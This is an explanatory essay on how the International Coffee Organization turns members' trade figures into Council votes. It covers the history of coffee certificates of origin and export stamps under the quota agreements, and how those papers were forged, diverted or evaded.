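# Certificates of origin and export statistics as evidence for voting shares in commodity bodies

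## How commodity agreements turned trade shares into votes

An international commodity agreement is a treaty among governments whose countries export or import a particular product, such as coffee or wheat. Some of these treaties tried to steady prices by limiting how much each exporter could sell, while others do little more than collect statistics and hold meetings. Many set up a council in which a member's votes depend on its trade. Someone then has to establish how much each country exported or imported, and the other members have to accept the figure. This makes the figures a political matter, because a larger figure for one country reduces the other members' votes.

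The International Coffee Organization (ICO) in London, created under the coffee agreement of 1962, still calculates its members' votes each year from a table of trade figures called the vote base. A body that weighted votes by trade in semiconductors would need a similar table, but would find it harder to decide which country a product comes from.

### Two sides with 1,000 votes each

The idea that buyers and sellers should have equal weight goes back at least to the 1940s. The chapter on commodity agreements in the *Havana Charter for an International Trade Organization* (1948), a treaty that never came into force, would have given importing countries as a group as many votes on matters of substance as exporting countries wherever an agreement controlled supply. Without some such rule, exporters could outvote importers on how much reached the market.

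The figure of 1,000 is just a convenient total to divide. An early postwar wheat agreement gave each side 1,000 votes and split them according to the quantities that each country had guaranteed to buy or sell. Those quantities were already written down, so nobody had to measure anything to count votes. Coffee votes depend on what members actually shipped, so counting them requires evidence of those shipments.

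The ICO counts exporters' and importers' votes separately, so a member's influence depends on its share of its own side's votes. The Council first tries to reach consensus. If that fails, a decision needs 70% of the exporting members' votes and 70% of the importing members' votes, counting only members present and voting. A member with more than 30% of its side's votes can therefore block a decision alone. A member's side also depends on trade figures, since an exporting member is one whose exports exceed its imports. The United States grows some coffee, but it sat with the importers while it was a member.

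### The coffee formula

The formula in use comes from the 2007 agreement, whose text Britain's Foreign and Commonwealth Office published as *International Coffee Agreement 2007* (2019). Each member gets five basic votes. The rest of the side's 1,000, the proportional votes, go to members according to their average volume of exports (for importers, imports) over the preceding four calendar years. For a side with *n* members:

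votes = 5 + (1,000 − 5*n*) × (member's average trade ÷ the side's total average trade)

The result has to be a whole number, and no member may hold two thirds or more of its side's votes.

Brazil, for example, exported 41.1 million bags of coffee in 2021, 39.5 million in 2022, 39.7 million in 2023 and 50.3 million in 2024, according to the International Coffee Organization's *Basis for the initial distribution of votes among exporting and importing Members* (2025). A bag is 60 kilograms of green (unroasted) coffee or its equivalent. A kilogram of roasted coffee counts as 1.19 kilograms of green, and a kilogram of instant as 2.6. The four-year average is 42,657,806 bags.

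*Redistribution of votes in the Council for coffee year 2025/26* (2026), the International Coffee Organization's table for the Council's March 2026 session, shows how export shares become votes. It covers 28 exporting members with full rights. Each gets five basic votes, which takes 140 of the 1,000 votes and leaves 860 to divide in proportion to average exports. Brazil's average is 41.07% of the 103,864,946 bags that those members exported, which gives it 353 of the 860. Its five basic votes bring its total to 358.

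The same trade figures can produce different vote totals depending on which members are counted. Five months earlier, *Distribution of votes for the calculation of contributions for coffee year 2025/26* (2025) had applied the ICO's formula to all 42 exporting members and given Brazil 325 votes. Fourteen members then dropped out of the calculation because they were far behind with their payments, and Brazil's total rose to 358. Those members accounted for only 1.3% of exports, but they held 70 basic votes, and most of Brazil's gain came from these. To gain the same 33 votes by overstating its trade, Brazil would have had to add nearly 8 million bags a year to its average. The 2007 agreement sets a two-thirds test for amendments, so Brazil could defeat one alone with 358 of 1,000 votes but not with 325 of 998. A vote table therefore needs evidence of which members are in good standing as well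 as evidence of trade, and a change in who is counted can move more votes than a large error in the trade figures. The ICO also recalculates the votes during the year, and its *Draft Agenda* (2026) for September listed another redistribution.

Among importing members, the two-thirds limit largely determines how votes are divided. The European Union, which belongs to the ICO as a single member, has 81.88% of the imports in the table. The formula alone would give it about 795 votes, but the limit holds it to 666, and the other importers divide the remaining 334. The EU's import figure therefore has little effect on its votes. Its average was 81.2 million bags in the July 2025 version of the vote base and 104.3 million by October, but it gets 666 votes on either figure. It would still get 666 if the true number were about 50 million.

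Elsewhere in the table, a vote corresponds to about 121,000 bags of average annual exports for a small or middling exporter, which is the exporters' total divided by 860. Brazil would need about 205,000 extra bags to gain a vote, because those bags would also raise the total. Much smaller amounts are lost in rounding. Madagascar's recorded exports rose from 1,024 bags in 2023 to 142,985 in 2024, a jump that a sceptical member would probably query, but its four-year average of 38,089 bags earns no proportional vote. Six of the 28 exporters, including Madagascar, have only their five basic votes, which are equivalent to exports of some 600,000 bags a year.

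The averaging protects less than it seems to. It cuts the weight of a false figure for one year to a quarter in any one vote table, but the figure counts in four consecutive tables.

### What a member gains from a false figure

A higher export figure brings a member more votes. When the coffee agreements limited exports, it could also bring a larger export quota, the most a member could ship in a given period. Under the 1983 agreement, 70% of the global quota was divided among members by past export performance and 30% by stocks of unsold coffee, according to the International Coffee Organization's *Glossary Of Terms Used*. Votes also mattered more in those years because the Council set the global quota annually.

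A low trade figure saves a member money, because under the 2007 agreement its annual contribution to the International Coffee Organization's budget is proportional to its votes. The organization's *Draft Administrative Budget for financial year 2025/26* (2025) put the contribution at £1,216 per vote, compared with £942 in 2020/21 and £1,300 in 2024/25. The arrears listed in March 2026 are consistent with that rate. Gabon, which had no recorded exports, owed £6,080, the contribution for five votes.

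A large exporter would save very little by under-reporting its exports. Brazil's 358 votes cost £435,328, or about a penny for each bag in its average, and a middling exporter that hid 121,000 bags a year would save £1,216. A government seems unlikely to falsify its trade statistics for that. The smallest exporters are charged heavily in relation to their trade (Nepal's charge comes to more than £5 a bag), but a false return would not help them, because a member that reports nothing still pays for its five basic votes. Such a member can, however, simply not pay. Fourteen of the 42 exporters had fallen far enough behind on payments to lose their votes, which suggests that the bill matters more than the vote to many small exporters, though poverty or administrative neglect could also explain the arrears.

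With quotas, the stake was the right to sell coffee, and the incentive to misreport changed over time. A country wanted high recorded exports in the years that would determine its quota. Once it had the quota, it had a reason to keep shipments off the record, because every recorded bag used up some of its allowance. The ICO's glossary has a term for each kind of error. A *fictitious shipment* is one that has a certificate but never took place, and an *undeclared shipment* is coffee that left the country without a certificate. Anyone judging an old export figure therefore needs to know whether that year's exports helped set a quota or counted against one.

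The 2007 agreement has no quotas, so members probably have much less incentive to misreport their exports than they did in the 1980s. A large exporter has a slight incentive to overstate them. The smallest members have almost no incentive either way, and errors in their returns are more likely to come from poor record-keeping than from deliberate misreporting.

The International Coffee Organization's *International Coffee Agreement 2022* (2022), a successor treaty, would change this balance. It would allocate half of the proportional votes by volume of trade and half by value, so declared prices would need proof as well as weights. Members' contributions would no longer depend on their votes but on their total imports and exports, again half by volume and half by value, with a minimum of 0.25% of the budget. The two-thirds limit would still apply to votes but not to contributions. The EU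 would then have a reason to prefer low import figures, since they would reduce its contribution without reducing its votes as long as it stayed above the limit.

The new text had not yet taken effect in March 2026. It needs members holding two thirds of the exporters' votes and two thirds of the importers' votes, and the International Coffee Organization's *Decisions and Resolutions adopted at the 141st Session* (2026) put the count at 28.3% for exporters and 15.2% for importers. Members preparing for it were already asking how revised conversion factors for processed coffee would affect their contributions. A change in the factor for instant coffee alters a country's recorded trade even if its actual shipments stay the same.

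### One shipment through three countries

What counts toward a country's export total depends on a few customs terms. Suppose, for example, that a Honduran exporter sends 1,000 bags of Honduran coffee to the Belgian port of Antwerp, and the coffee ends up with a roaster in Switzerland.

The *country of origin* remains Honduras throughout the journey, because the ICO defines origin as the country where the coffee grew. A *customs territory* is the area within which one set of customs rules and duties applies. Honduras and Switzerland each have their own, but Belgium shares one with the rest of the EU, so the bags could go on from Antwerp to Milan without crossing a customs frontier.

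What happens at Antwerp decides how many times the coffee enters the statistics. If the bags wait in a warehouse under customs control and then leave for Switzerland, the EU has not imported them. This is *transshipment*, which the coffee rules call re-shipment. If a Belgian trader instead clears the bags through customs, so that they are free for sale or processing in the EU, and afterwards sells them to the Swiss roaster, the EU has imported them and then made a *re-export*. The coffee is the same and so is the route, but the records differ:

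| At Antwerp | Honduran exports | EU imports | EU re-exports | Swiss imports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transshipment | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Import, then re-export | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

In the second case, 1,000 bags of coffee add 2,000 bags to the importing members' total. The 2007 formula counts imports without subtracting re-exports, so a trading hub can gain votes from coffee it sells on to other countries. This would change a smaller hub's votes, but not the EU's, because of the two-thirds limit. In the March 2026 table, the importing members' total is larger than the exporting members', 127.4 million bags against 105.2 million, even with the suspended exporters added back. Double counting and coffee from countries outside the ICO are likely reasons.

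Export and import records can also differ on where the coffee went, even when both are correct. The Honduran record gives the destination the exporter intended on the day of shipment, which may well be Belgium, while the Swiss record gives Honduras as the origin.

On the exporting side, one country could be credited with another's crop. If the 1,000 bags had first crossed into Guatemala and left from there as Guatemalan coffee, two countries' shares would be wrong even though the total was right. Detecting the error would require evidence of origin, because a record of what passed through the port would not reveal it. The 2022 text would make this error less important for votes because it defines exports as shipments "from any origin", which on a plain reading lets a country count foreign coffee that it sells on.

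The origin of coffee is easy to determine because a bean grows in only one place. Manufactured goods may pass through several countries before they are finished, so customs law commonly assigns them to the country of their *substantial transformation*, the production step that it treats as determining origin. If the Belgian trader roasted the beans before selling them, a customs service that used this test might well call the coffee Belgian, but the ICO would still call it Honduran.

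The certificate of origin records this trade. An importer shows customs a preferential certificate to pay less duty under a trade agreement or a scheme for poorer countries. A non-preferential certificate, such as the ICO's, only states where the goods come from. Under the 2007 agreement, the ICO's certificate is used to help collect statistics and establish how much each member has exported. Every export by an exporting member must have one, issued by a certifying agency that the exporting country picks and the ICO approves.

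A false preferential certificate costs the importing country revenue, so its customs officers have a reason to check. But importers request these certificates only when there is duty to save, and a cheat will name whichever country has the lowest rate, so a count of them would give a distorted picture of trade. The ICO's certificate is meant to cover every shipment, as a basis for allocating votes must. But a false one costs the importing country no revenue, and the agency that issues it answers to the country whose votes are at stake. Importing countries' customs services had more reason to check it in the quota years, when it also needed export stamps to show that the coffee counted against the exporter's quota.

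## Certificates of origin and export stamps in the coffee quota system

Customs officers in importing countries had little reason of their own to look for false coffee certificates, so the quota agreements obliged member countries to check them. While quotas applied, ICO members had to turn away coffee that arrived without the right papers. The organization built up a system of forms, stamps and returned copies that let its London staff track a shipment at both export and import. The system existed to hold exporters to their quotas. It was only loosely connected with their votes, and hardly at all under the first two agreements.

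### From certificates to stamps

Article 44 of the United Nations' *International Coffee Agreement, 1962* (1962) required a certificate of origin for every export of coffee from the member that had grown it. An agency chosen by the exporting country issued the certificate. The original accompanied the export documents, and a copy went to the ICO. The Council had to verify the certificates so that it could tell at any time how much each member had exported. Members also had to bar any coffee that arrived from another member without a certificate.

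In his 1963 article *The International Coffee Agreement*, Bilder, a State Department lawyer who had chaired the conference's legal and drafting group, treated the certificates as a way to police the quotas. The penalties he listed applied only after the extra coffee was on the market. A member that exceeded its quarterly quota lost the excess from a later quota, and for a second offence it lost twice the excess. The Council could expel it for a third. Nothing in the certificate itself stopped an agency from issuing more of them after the quota had run out.

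The United Nations' *International Coffee Agreement, 1968* (1968) closed some gaps in the 1962 treaty. The 1962 ban covered coffee "from any other Member", which left it arguable whether the ban applied to coffee that had passed through a non-member. The 1968 ban expressly covered coffee arriving either directly or through a non-member. Certificates for coffee bound for non-members went straight to London instead of travelling with the goods, so nobody could use them to bring other coffee into a member country. The ICO also had to approve the certifying agencies, and private agencies had to keep their records for two years and open them on request. However, the Council could reject certificates from any agency under the 1962 treaty, while the equivalent power in 1968 covered only non-government agencies, so a government that certified its own exports became harder to disqualify.

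The articles on certificates in the 1962 and 1968 treaties do not mention export stamps. The ICO's Executive Board, a smaller body elected by the Council, approved full rules for the stamps on 31 July 1978, but the stamps are probably older. The 1968 treaty called for a "valid" certificate and left the Council to write the rules on validity, which would fit a stamp system already running or about to start. That would mean the stamps were introduced in the later 1960s.

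The way the stamps worked indicates that they were meant to stop exporting countries from exceeding their quotas by issuing more certificates. The International Coffee Organization in London supplied each exporting country with enough stamps to cover the weight of its quota, and importing member countries could not accept a certificate without them. An agency that had used up its stamps could still fill in certificates, but these would no longer get coffee into a member country.

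### One shipment under the 1978 rules

The Council of the European Communities' *Council Regulation (EEC) No 2436/79* (1979) included the 1978 rules as an annex and made them binding throughout the European Economic Community (EEC), the forerunner of the EU. The rules applied only while quotas were in effect. If Honduras, Belgium and Switzerland are all treated as members, the 1,000 bags (60,000 kilograms) of Honduran coffee bound for Antwerp can show how the rules worked.

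Before any coffee was shipped, the Executive Director, the ICO's chief official, appointed a bank in each producing country to hold its stamps. The bank had to be independent of both the certifying agency and the national coffee authority. It received enough stamps for six months of permitted exports, plus a reserve, and released them to the agency each quarter on the Executive Director's instructions. This kept the people who issued certificates away from the main supply of stamps. A country without such a bank instead got its quarterly stamps directly from London.

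The stamps came in ten values, from 25 to 300,000 kilograms, each in its own colour. Each stamp carried a country code and a code for the coffee year, which runs from October to September. Honduras could not sell its spare stamps to a neighbour or save them for the following year.

The exporter then marked the bags with numbers for the country, the grower or exporter, and the parcel. For example, 27/1/17 meant the seventeenth parcel from exporter 1 in country 27. Parcel numbers restarted at 1 each October and ran in sequence, so a repeated or missing number would need explaining. Because the mark also appeared on the certificate, a trader could not easily use the certificate for different coffee.

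Form O was the certificate for shipments to other members. It listed the country where the coffee grew, the destination, the ship, the ports, the number of bags and the net weight. The certifying agency stuck export stamps on the back to match that weight, so the Honduran parcel could have two stamps of 30,000 kilograms. The smallest stamp covered 25 kilograms, so the rules allowed up to 24 kilograms without a stamp, though this excess still counted against the quota. Processed coffee needed stamps for its equivalent weight in green coffee, which was three tonnes for each tonne of instant coffee.

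The agency or the customs service cancelled the stamps before export to prevent reuse, but left them legible. The stamps had to be on the certificate itself, not on an attached sheet, presumably because someone could move a sheet to another certificate.

Honduran customs added its seal once it was satisfied that the coffee was about to leave. This involved a second office that had some knowledge of the actual goods but answered to the same government as the certifying agency. Because customs added the seal shortly before departure, it could not prove that a ship had sailed. For that, officials in London relied on the bill of lading, the shipping company's record of what it had taken on board.

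The original of Form O travelled with the shipping documents. Agencies sent the first copy, on green paper, to London with a copy of the bill of lading within 21 days of shipment. They sent these in batches of no more than 50 sets with a numbered covering note, and posted a copy of the note separately. If a batch went missing, staff in London would still know which certificates had been in it.

When the coffee entered Belgium, customs took the original certificate from the importer so that it could not be used again. An official filled in the customs entry number and the place and date of import, sealed the certificate, and sent it to London within 30 days of the end of the month.

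The ICO in London then had the first copy of each numbered certificate from the exporting end and the original from the importing end, and could compare them. A first copy without an original might mean that the coffee did not exist, that it had gone somewhere else, or that a customs office was slow to send the original. An original without a first copy suggested forgery, or an agency that had issued a certificate and failed to report it. Members also had to report by the 15th of each month how much weight in stamps they had used, which could be compared with the bank's separate account of the stamps it had released. Unused stamps were returned at the end of the year, and an independent auditor examined the ICO's stamp accounts.

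A time limit helped with the matching. Form O expired nine months after the end of the calendar quarter in which the agency issued it, so a certificate dated 10 January was valid until 31 December. Without an expiry date, an unused certificate could still have been used years later to import a different parcel. A trader whose coffee had been in a warehouse too long could apply for an extension, but had to explain the delay and supply a written declaration from the warehouse manager.

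The rules on weight were less strict at the importing end. Customs could admit a parcel that weighed up to 1% more than the certificate showed, provided there were no extra bags. For the Honduran coffee, the tolerance was 600 kilograms, compared with 24 at the port of export. An exporter could in principle have exceeded its quota by nearly 1% by overfilling every bag. But customs had to write any difference it found on the certificate, so evidence of a persistent pattern would have reached London. Customs could also overlook illegible marks or a wrong destination on the same condition. Without this leeway, ports would probably have come to a standstill.

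Stamps also gave the ICO some power over members' record-keeping. The Executive Director could hold back 10% of a member's next quarterly supply of stamps if its certificate copies or stamp reports came late. He could also deduct stamps to make up for earlier certificates that had carried too few. A government that neglected its paperwork therefore risked a delay in its coffee exports.

### Coffee that changed course

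Form O covered only the simplest journey. The 1978 rules provided four more forms, mostly to stop traders from changing routes to escape the quota or use one certificate twice.

| Form | Coffee covered | Stamps | Original certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| O | Exports by the growing country to a member | Export stamps | Travels with the shipping papers |
| X | Exports by the growing country to a non-member | None | Goes straight to London |
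| R | Re-exports | None | Travels with the papers, or goes to London if the buyer is in a non-member |
| RS | Re-shipments of coffee held under customs control | None | Same as Form R |
| T | Coffee in transit, including split parcels, and imports from non-members | Transit stamps | Travels with the papers, or goes to London if the buyer is in a non-member |

Form X dealt with the most obvious way around the quota. Sales to non-members used no stamps, so an exporter short of stamps could declare a non-member destination and then have the coffee sent on to a member. The rules required every bag sold to a non-member to carry "NON-MEMBER" in bold red letters. The certificate did not travel with the coffee, and nobody could exchange it for another form. A similar problem had already arisen over "new markets", a list of countries with low coffee consumption to which members could export outside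 their quotas. The Soviet Union and China were on the original list. The 1968 agreement required bags bound for these countries to be marked "New Market", told other members to refuse them, and counted any of the coffee that still reached quota markets against the exporting country's quota.

As a trade statistic, a count of export stamps covers only a country's exports to members. Its total exports would include the coffee shipped to non-members on Form X, for which no foreign customs service returned a certificate. A fictitious shipment to a non-member would also have used no stamps. Form X was backed by a bill of lading, so it did not rest on the exporter's word alone, but it was much weaker evidence than a Form O returned from Antwerp.

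If a trader cleared the Honduran coffee through customs in Belgium and then sold it to the Swiss roaster, a Belgian agency issued Form R for the re-export. The form needed no new stamps because the stamped original had already gone to London. The agency had to record the original's number only "to the extent possible", so coffee leaving a trading hub could not always be matched to the coffee that had entered it.

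The rules were stricter when an exporting country issued Form R. Honduras, for example, first had to satisfy the Executive Director in each case that it had imported the coffee, and the proof had to include the original certificate. Without this check, it could have passed off its own crop as a neighbour's and exported it without stamps.

If the bags instead stayed under customs control at Antwerp, Belgian customs withdrew Form O on arrival, and an agency issued Form RS when the bags left for Switzerland. In this case, the agency did have to keep the number of the withdrawn certificate. Form RS also helped keep the shipment out of Belgium's import figures.

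Form T was for coffee that a member had neither imported nor placed under customs control, including coffee still at sea. Traders used it mainly to split parcels. The trader handed in the original certificate, and the certifying agency credited the weight shown on it to a transit stamp account in the trader's name. The trader could then ask for several smaller certificates. If 35,000 kilograms of the Honduran coffee went to Zurich and 25,000 to Rotterdam, the agency would issue two Forms T, attach transit stamps for those weights and reduce the account to zero.

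New certificates drawn on a trader's account could never cover more coffee than the certificate the trader had surrendered, and the agency also had to be satisfied that the coffee was where the trader said it was. The smallest transit stamp was worth 5 kilograms, so at most 4 kilograms could go without a stamp. The International Coffee Organization in London sent an importing country more transit stamps only when it received the old certificates. Otherwise a trader with one parcel might have obtained certificates for two.

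The rules also covered certificates that were no longer needed or had been lost. If a trader redirected coffee to a non-member, an agency took back the certificate and did not replace it, since the coffee no longer needed one and the old certificate might be used for another parcel. If a certificate was lost, the owner had to supply details of the coffee and written confirmation from the issuing agency. For a Form O or T, a bank also had to confirm that the form had carried the stamps. The Executive Director could then ask customs to admit the coffee, while declaring the missing certificate invalid and warning other members.

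### Why importers had to refuse uncertified coffee

The system depended on importing countries refusing coffee that arrived without a certificate, since certificates otherwise had no value to traders. Without that refusal, an exporter that had reached its quota could ship more coffee uncertified. The stamps would still balance and every first copy in London would still match an original, because the extra coffee would not appear in the ICO's records.

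The quota system also needed enough importing countries to take part. According to Bilder, the United States accounted for half of world coffee imports in the early 1960s and Europe for about two fifths. If either had admitted uncertified coffee, exporters could have sold almost as much as they wanted outside their quotas.

When the 1962 treaty came provisionally into force on 1 July 1963, the United States, its largest importing member, did not yet have the legal power to enforce the certificates. The Senate had consented to the treaty by 69 votes to 20 that May, but the administration needed a separate law before it could refuse coffee at the border. When the United States notified the United Nations in June that it intended to ratify, it stated that it was not yet taking on the obligations that required legislation.

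The Senate Finance Committee's report on the bill granting this power argued that a ban on uncertified coffee would help exporting countries police their own quota systems. This seems right, because an exporting country's government had to restrain its own growers and traders, many of whom would have preferred to sell, and could do so more easily if they had no legal way to sell to the main markets without certificates. The committee also expected the certificates to help check export statistics and reveal quota violations.

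In the EEC, the 1979 regulation gave the refusal legal force. Importers had to produce the prescribed certificate at the customs office where they cleared the coffee. The only general exemption was for samples and parcels of up to one bag.

Coffee from non-members needed a different restriction because those countries had no quotas or stamps. If importing members had admitted it freely, a producing country could have gained by staying outside the agreement, and a member's surplus could have entered under a non-member's name. The 1962 agreement provided for limits if members' share of world exports fell below 95%, or if the Council found that non-members were disturbing members' trade. In 1968 the basic limit became each importer's average purchases from non-members during 1960–1962. Under the 1978 rules, non-member coffee entered on Form T with specially marked transit stamps, up to a fixed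 annual amount.

Under both the 1962 and 1968 agreements, importing members could lose their voting rights if they broke these limits, but they had little else at stake in the daily paperwork. Thorough customs checks protected coffee prices for exporters, at some cost to consumers in the importing country. The system relied heavily on officials whose governments had joined partly for foreign policy reasons, so the forgery and diversion that followed are not very surprising.

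### The lighter rules for years without quotas

The Council could suspend quotas when the market did not seem to need them, but certificates continued because the members still wanted the statistics. In the 1976 agreement, reproduced in the Dutch treaty series (Tractatenblad, 1976), members recognized certificates as "a vital source of information" on the coffee trade. But while quotas were suspended, responsibility for the proper use of certificates passed to the exporting members.

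The Council of the European Communities' *Council Regulation (EEC) No 678/87* (1987) printed the rules that applied while quotas were suspended under the 1983 agreement. Only Forms O and X remained, and they needed no stamps and did not expire. Most importantly, coffee could enter the EEC without any certificate.

Many requirements on the exporting side stayed the same. Bags carried a unique mark, customs sealed the certificate, and the first copy and bill of lading had to reach London within 21 days. Agencies kept records for four years. The Executive Director could still ask for port and customs records, but the rules no longer listed contracts and other commercial documents among the papers he could request.

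Importing members were supposed to cooperate "fully" in collecting certificates but were not obliged to demand them. Exporting countries had to make their exporters ask buyers to present the originals. The coffee could enter whether or not the buyer did so, but when an original was presented, customs checked the quantity, completed the form and returned it to London.

When quotas were in force, an unmatched first copy was a reason to investigate, because the coffee should not have entered a member country unless the original certificate was surrendered. In periods without quotas, an unmatched copy meant much less, since the buyer might not have bothered to surrender the original. The ICO could still compare the exporter's certificates with bills of lading and importing countries' statistics, but it had lost its most direct check on individual shipments.

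In years without quotas, a country was more likely to exaggerate its exports than to hide them, and the lighter rules were badly suited to catching exaggeration. A buyer could not present an original certificate for coffee that did not exist, but under these rules a missing certificate would attract little attention.

### Which figures set exporters' votes

Under the 1962 and 1968 agreements, certificates did not directly determine an exporter's votes. Each member received up to five basic votes, with a maximum of 150 for all exporters together. The remaining votes went to exporters in proportion to their basic export quotas. Governments had negotiated these fixed quotas and listed them in an annex to the treaty, and the Council used them to divide each year's permitted exports.

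These quotas could differ from actual trade by enough to affect a country's votes. Brazil's basic quota in 1962 was 18 million bags out of about 45.6 million, or 39.5%, while Bilder put its share of actual world exports in 1961/62 at 36%. The gap gave Brazil about 30 more votes than its export share would have, although the totals are not exactly comparable because the quota total covers the countries in the annex and the export total covers the whole world. Colombia's share of the quotas was slightly smaller than its share of exports.

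If all 36 exporting countries in the annex had joined separately, each proportional vote would have corresponded to about 53,000 bags of basic quota. Honduras, with a basic quota of 285,000 bags, would have received five of these votes. A shipment of 1,000 bags to Antwerp would have used stamps for 60,000 kilograms but would not have changed Honduras's votes, and neither would a forged certificate or a smuggled cargo. The 1962 quotas could not be revised for three years, and they would then continue for the rest of the agreement unless members agreed on new ones.

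The 1968 agreement tied votes to quotas even more explicitly by giving no proportional votes to exporters without a basic quota. Liberia, for example, could export 60,000 bags in 1968/69 but had no basic quota, so the trade recorded on its certificates earned it no proportional votes.

Importing members' votes depended on their average recorded imports over the preceding three years. Members had to report their imports to the ICO regularly, and the ICO could compare those reports with the original certificates that customs returned. However, no member could have more than 400 votes, so a moderate error in the United States' figures would not have changed its votes. The two-thirds limit has a similar effect for the EU today.

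Certificates could still affect an exporter's votes indirectly by providing evidence that it had broken the agreement, since the Council could suspend the votes of a member in breach. Trade figures also determined whether a member counted as an exporter or an importer, by the same test as today. That test appears in the 1983 agreement (Tractatenblad, 1983), and the result would rarely have been close for a major grower.

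Certificates could also have an indirect effect through the quotas. They could not have influenced the 1962 quota figures, which predated the certificate system, but by the time governments negotiated later quotas, the ICO had years of certified exports on file. Quotas under the 1983 agreement rested largely on past exports, so a dispute over old shipments could affect how much a country had the right to export.

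The voting formula switched from basic quotas to average exports, probably with the 1976 agreement, and the 2007 agreement also uses average exports. After the switch, an error in the export record could affect the allocation of votes without any negotiation in between. This included errors from years when quotas were not in force and importers did not have to ask for a certificate.

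## How coffee certificates were forged, misused and evaded

To sell more coffee than a quota allowed, exporters and traders had to get the excess past customs in an importing member country. Some forged the certificate or its stamps, and others used genuine papers issued for other coffee. Traders could also declare coffee for a non-member country and then divert it to a member, or carry it over a land border so that the neighbouring country certified it as its own crop. These methods all put extra coffee on the market, but they caused different errors in the trade figures.

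Suppose that 1,000 bags of Honduran coffee reach Antwerp outside Honduras's quota. The ICO's certificate records in London would show these exports for the extra coffee:

| How the coffee got in | Honduras to members | Honduras to non-members | Guatemala to members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged or reused Honduran papers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Declared for a non-member, then diverted | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Smuggled into Guatemala and certified there | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |

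Under the 1962 and 1968 agreements, exporters' votes followed basic quotas, so such errors did not directly affect them, but by the 1980s they could. *The world coffee market and the international coffee agreement* (Pieterse and Silvis, 1988), a study researched largely at the ICO, reports that the 1983 agreement gave each exporter four basic votes and allocated the rest according to average exports to importing members over four years. Coffee sold to non-members earned no votes. Honduras's vote base would therefore be 1,000 bags too low in all three cases, but only the smuggling would credit the missing bags to another exporter.

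Hardly anyone evaded the certificate system to influence votes, though. In June 1986 exporters divided 856 votes according to trade, and their sales to members had averaged about 57 million bags a year, so each vote corresponded to about 66,000 bags. That much coffee was worth about $12 million at $1.40 a pound, the top of the agreement's price range. Nobody would have given up such sales to protect a vote, so evasion changed voting shares only as a by-product.

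### Forged certificates and stamps

In the first years of the quotas, forgers only had to copy a printed form. Pieterse and Silvis report that forgery was so frequent that the ICO introduced export stamps in 1965/66, which forgers then had to copy as well.

By one estimate from the ICO's records, shipments above quota came to 9% of annual quotas in 1965/66, or about 4 million bags. They may still have been as high as 8% the next year, then fell considerably. This fall is consistent with the stamps having worked, though not at once. But Brazil also destroyed about 40% of its coffee trees between 1962 and 1967, which left less surplus coffee to ship above quota, and the 1968 agreement tightened the rules. The estimate covers only the excess shipments the ICO detected, so better forgery would also have lowered the figure.

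By 1983 forgers were copying both certificates and stamps. *Enabling Legislation for the 1983 International Coffee Agreement* (1983), the record of a Senate Finance Committee hearing, reprints a warning that the ICO sent to American coffee buyers that May. Forged certificates had covered some sales made in the name of two Philippine shippers. The Philippine authorities had confiscated the firms' remaining forged certificates and stamps, but the ICO thought that more shipments might still be on their way.

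The warning explained how to recognize the forgeries. On the forged certificates, a line in one box was made of dots instead of a pattern of dashes and strokes, and the perforations on their stamps were coarse. Rubbing a genuine stamp with a fluorescent marking pen made the word "cancelled" appear several times across it, while a counterfeit did not react.

The pen was a good test for forgery, but within three days the US Customs Service had told importers not to use it, because Customs would not accept stamps that the pen had defaced. Importers who doubted a certificate were to take it to a customs specialist instead.

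They could also telex the certificate's number to London, with the weight, ship, date and bag mark. This was probably the better check, because a forger could improve the perforations but would have found it harder to get a matching copy into the ICO's files. A telex could get an answer before the buyer paid, whereas the ICO's routine comparison of copies came too late to stop a shipment.

The warning gave no quantity, and the forged papers did not show where the coffee had grown. It might have been surplus Philippine coffee or coffee from another country. Without this information, nobody could have corrected the export figures, even after detecting the forgery.

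The *Journal of Commerce*, a trade newspaper, gave a rough idea of what Customs was catching when it reported in May 1983 that the service had seized 11.2 million pounds of coffee, worth about $15 million, in six months. That is about 85,000 bags, or less than 1% of what the United States imported in half a year in the mid-1970s. The figure reached the Senate Finance Committee in a letter from lawyers who wanted the committee to punish exporting countries rather than "unsuspecting" American importers. The lawyers had an interest in making enforcement look harsh, but they took the number from the newspaper. Its main weakness is that it covers only coffee that customs officers looked for and found. Even if all 85,000 bags had come from one country, the loss would have been worth only about a third of a vote after four-year averaging.

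Seizures gave importers a reason to examine the papers, since they could lose the shipment and face a penalty of up to its full value. The lawyers argued that the law on the coffee agreement allowed Customs to refuse entry but not to seize the goods, and that importers only received the documents foreign shippers sent them. The second argument is partly fair, although a buyer offered coffee at a large discount might have questioned the low price.

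### Genuine papers for the wrong coffee

A pen test would not have exposed a genuine stamp on the wrong certificate. The lawyers' letter mentions stolen documents as one source of papers, but gives no cases or quantities.

Exporters also competed for stamps within their own countries. An Ecuadorian exporter told the magazine *World Coffee & Tea* in June 1983 that Ecuador had about 15 coffee companies before the quota system and now had more than 40 exporters, some of them "phantom" firms and cooperatives. These presumably existed to claim a share of the quota and sell it on. This was unfair to established exporters, but the national export figure was still correct because the coffee was Ecuadorian and within Ecuador's quota.

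A country with more stamps than coffee was a greater danger to the accuracy of the trade figures. The Spectator's *Coffee-housing* (1984), a column written after drought and bushfires had damaged African crops, explained that such a country might keep quiet because, if it could not fill its quota, a neighbour would get it the following year. Pieterse and Silvis likewise found producers reluctant to declare a shortfall because admitting one could weaken them in the next quota negotiations. Under the formal rules, failing to declare a shortfall could also lead to a reduced quota.

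A country with more stamps than coffee could have bought a neighbour's surplus and certified it as its own. Its customs officers would have seen real bags leaving the port, and the two copies of the certificate would have matched in London. The country would have protected its quota and its votes with coffee it had not grown. Such shipments would have left so little trace that their frequency cannot be judged from the lack of documented cases.

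Relabelling coffee as the crop of a non-member was another way to avoid the stamps. Under the American law reproduced in *Title 19—Customs Duties*, the president could prohibit coffee from an ICO member if it lacked valid papers, but could only limit coffee from non-members. Indonesia was a member with far more coffee than its quota allowed, and China was not a member. In 1984 the US government sued three companies for allegedly importing Indonesian coffee labelled as Chinese. The alleged value was $4,961,673, according to the judge's opinion in *United States v. Gold Mountain Coffee, Ltd* (Restani, 1984). The government sought the coffee and a penalty of the same amount, and the defendants counterclaimed for damages (Restani, 1984).

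If the coffee was worth about as much per pound as the coffee seized the year before, the case involved about 28,000 bags. If the government's account is right, import statistics would have counted those bags as coming from China instead of Indonesia. Avoiding the quota is a plausible motive, but this is an inference, because the customs statute punishes a false statement of origin whatever the reason.

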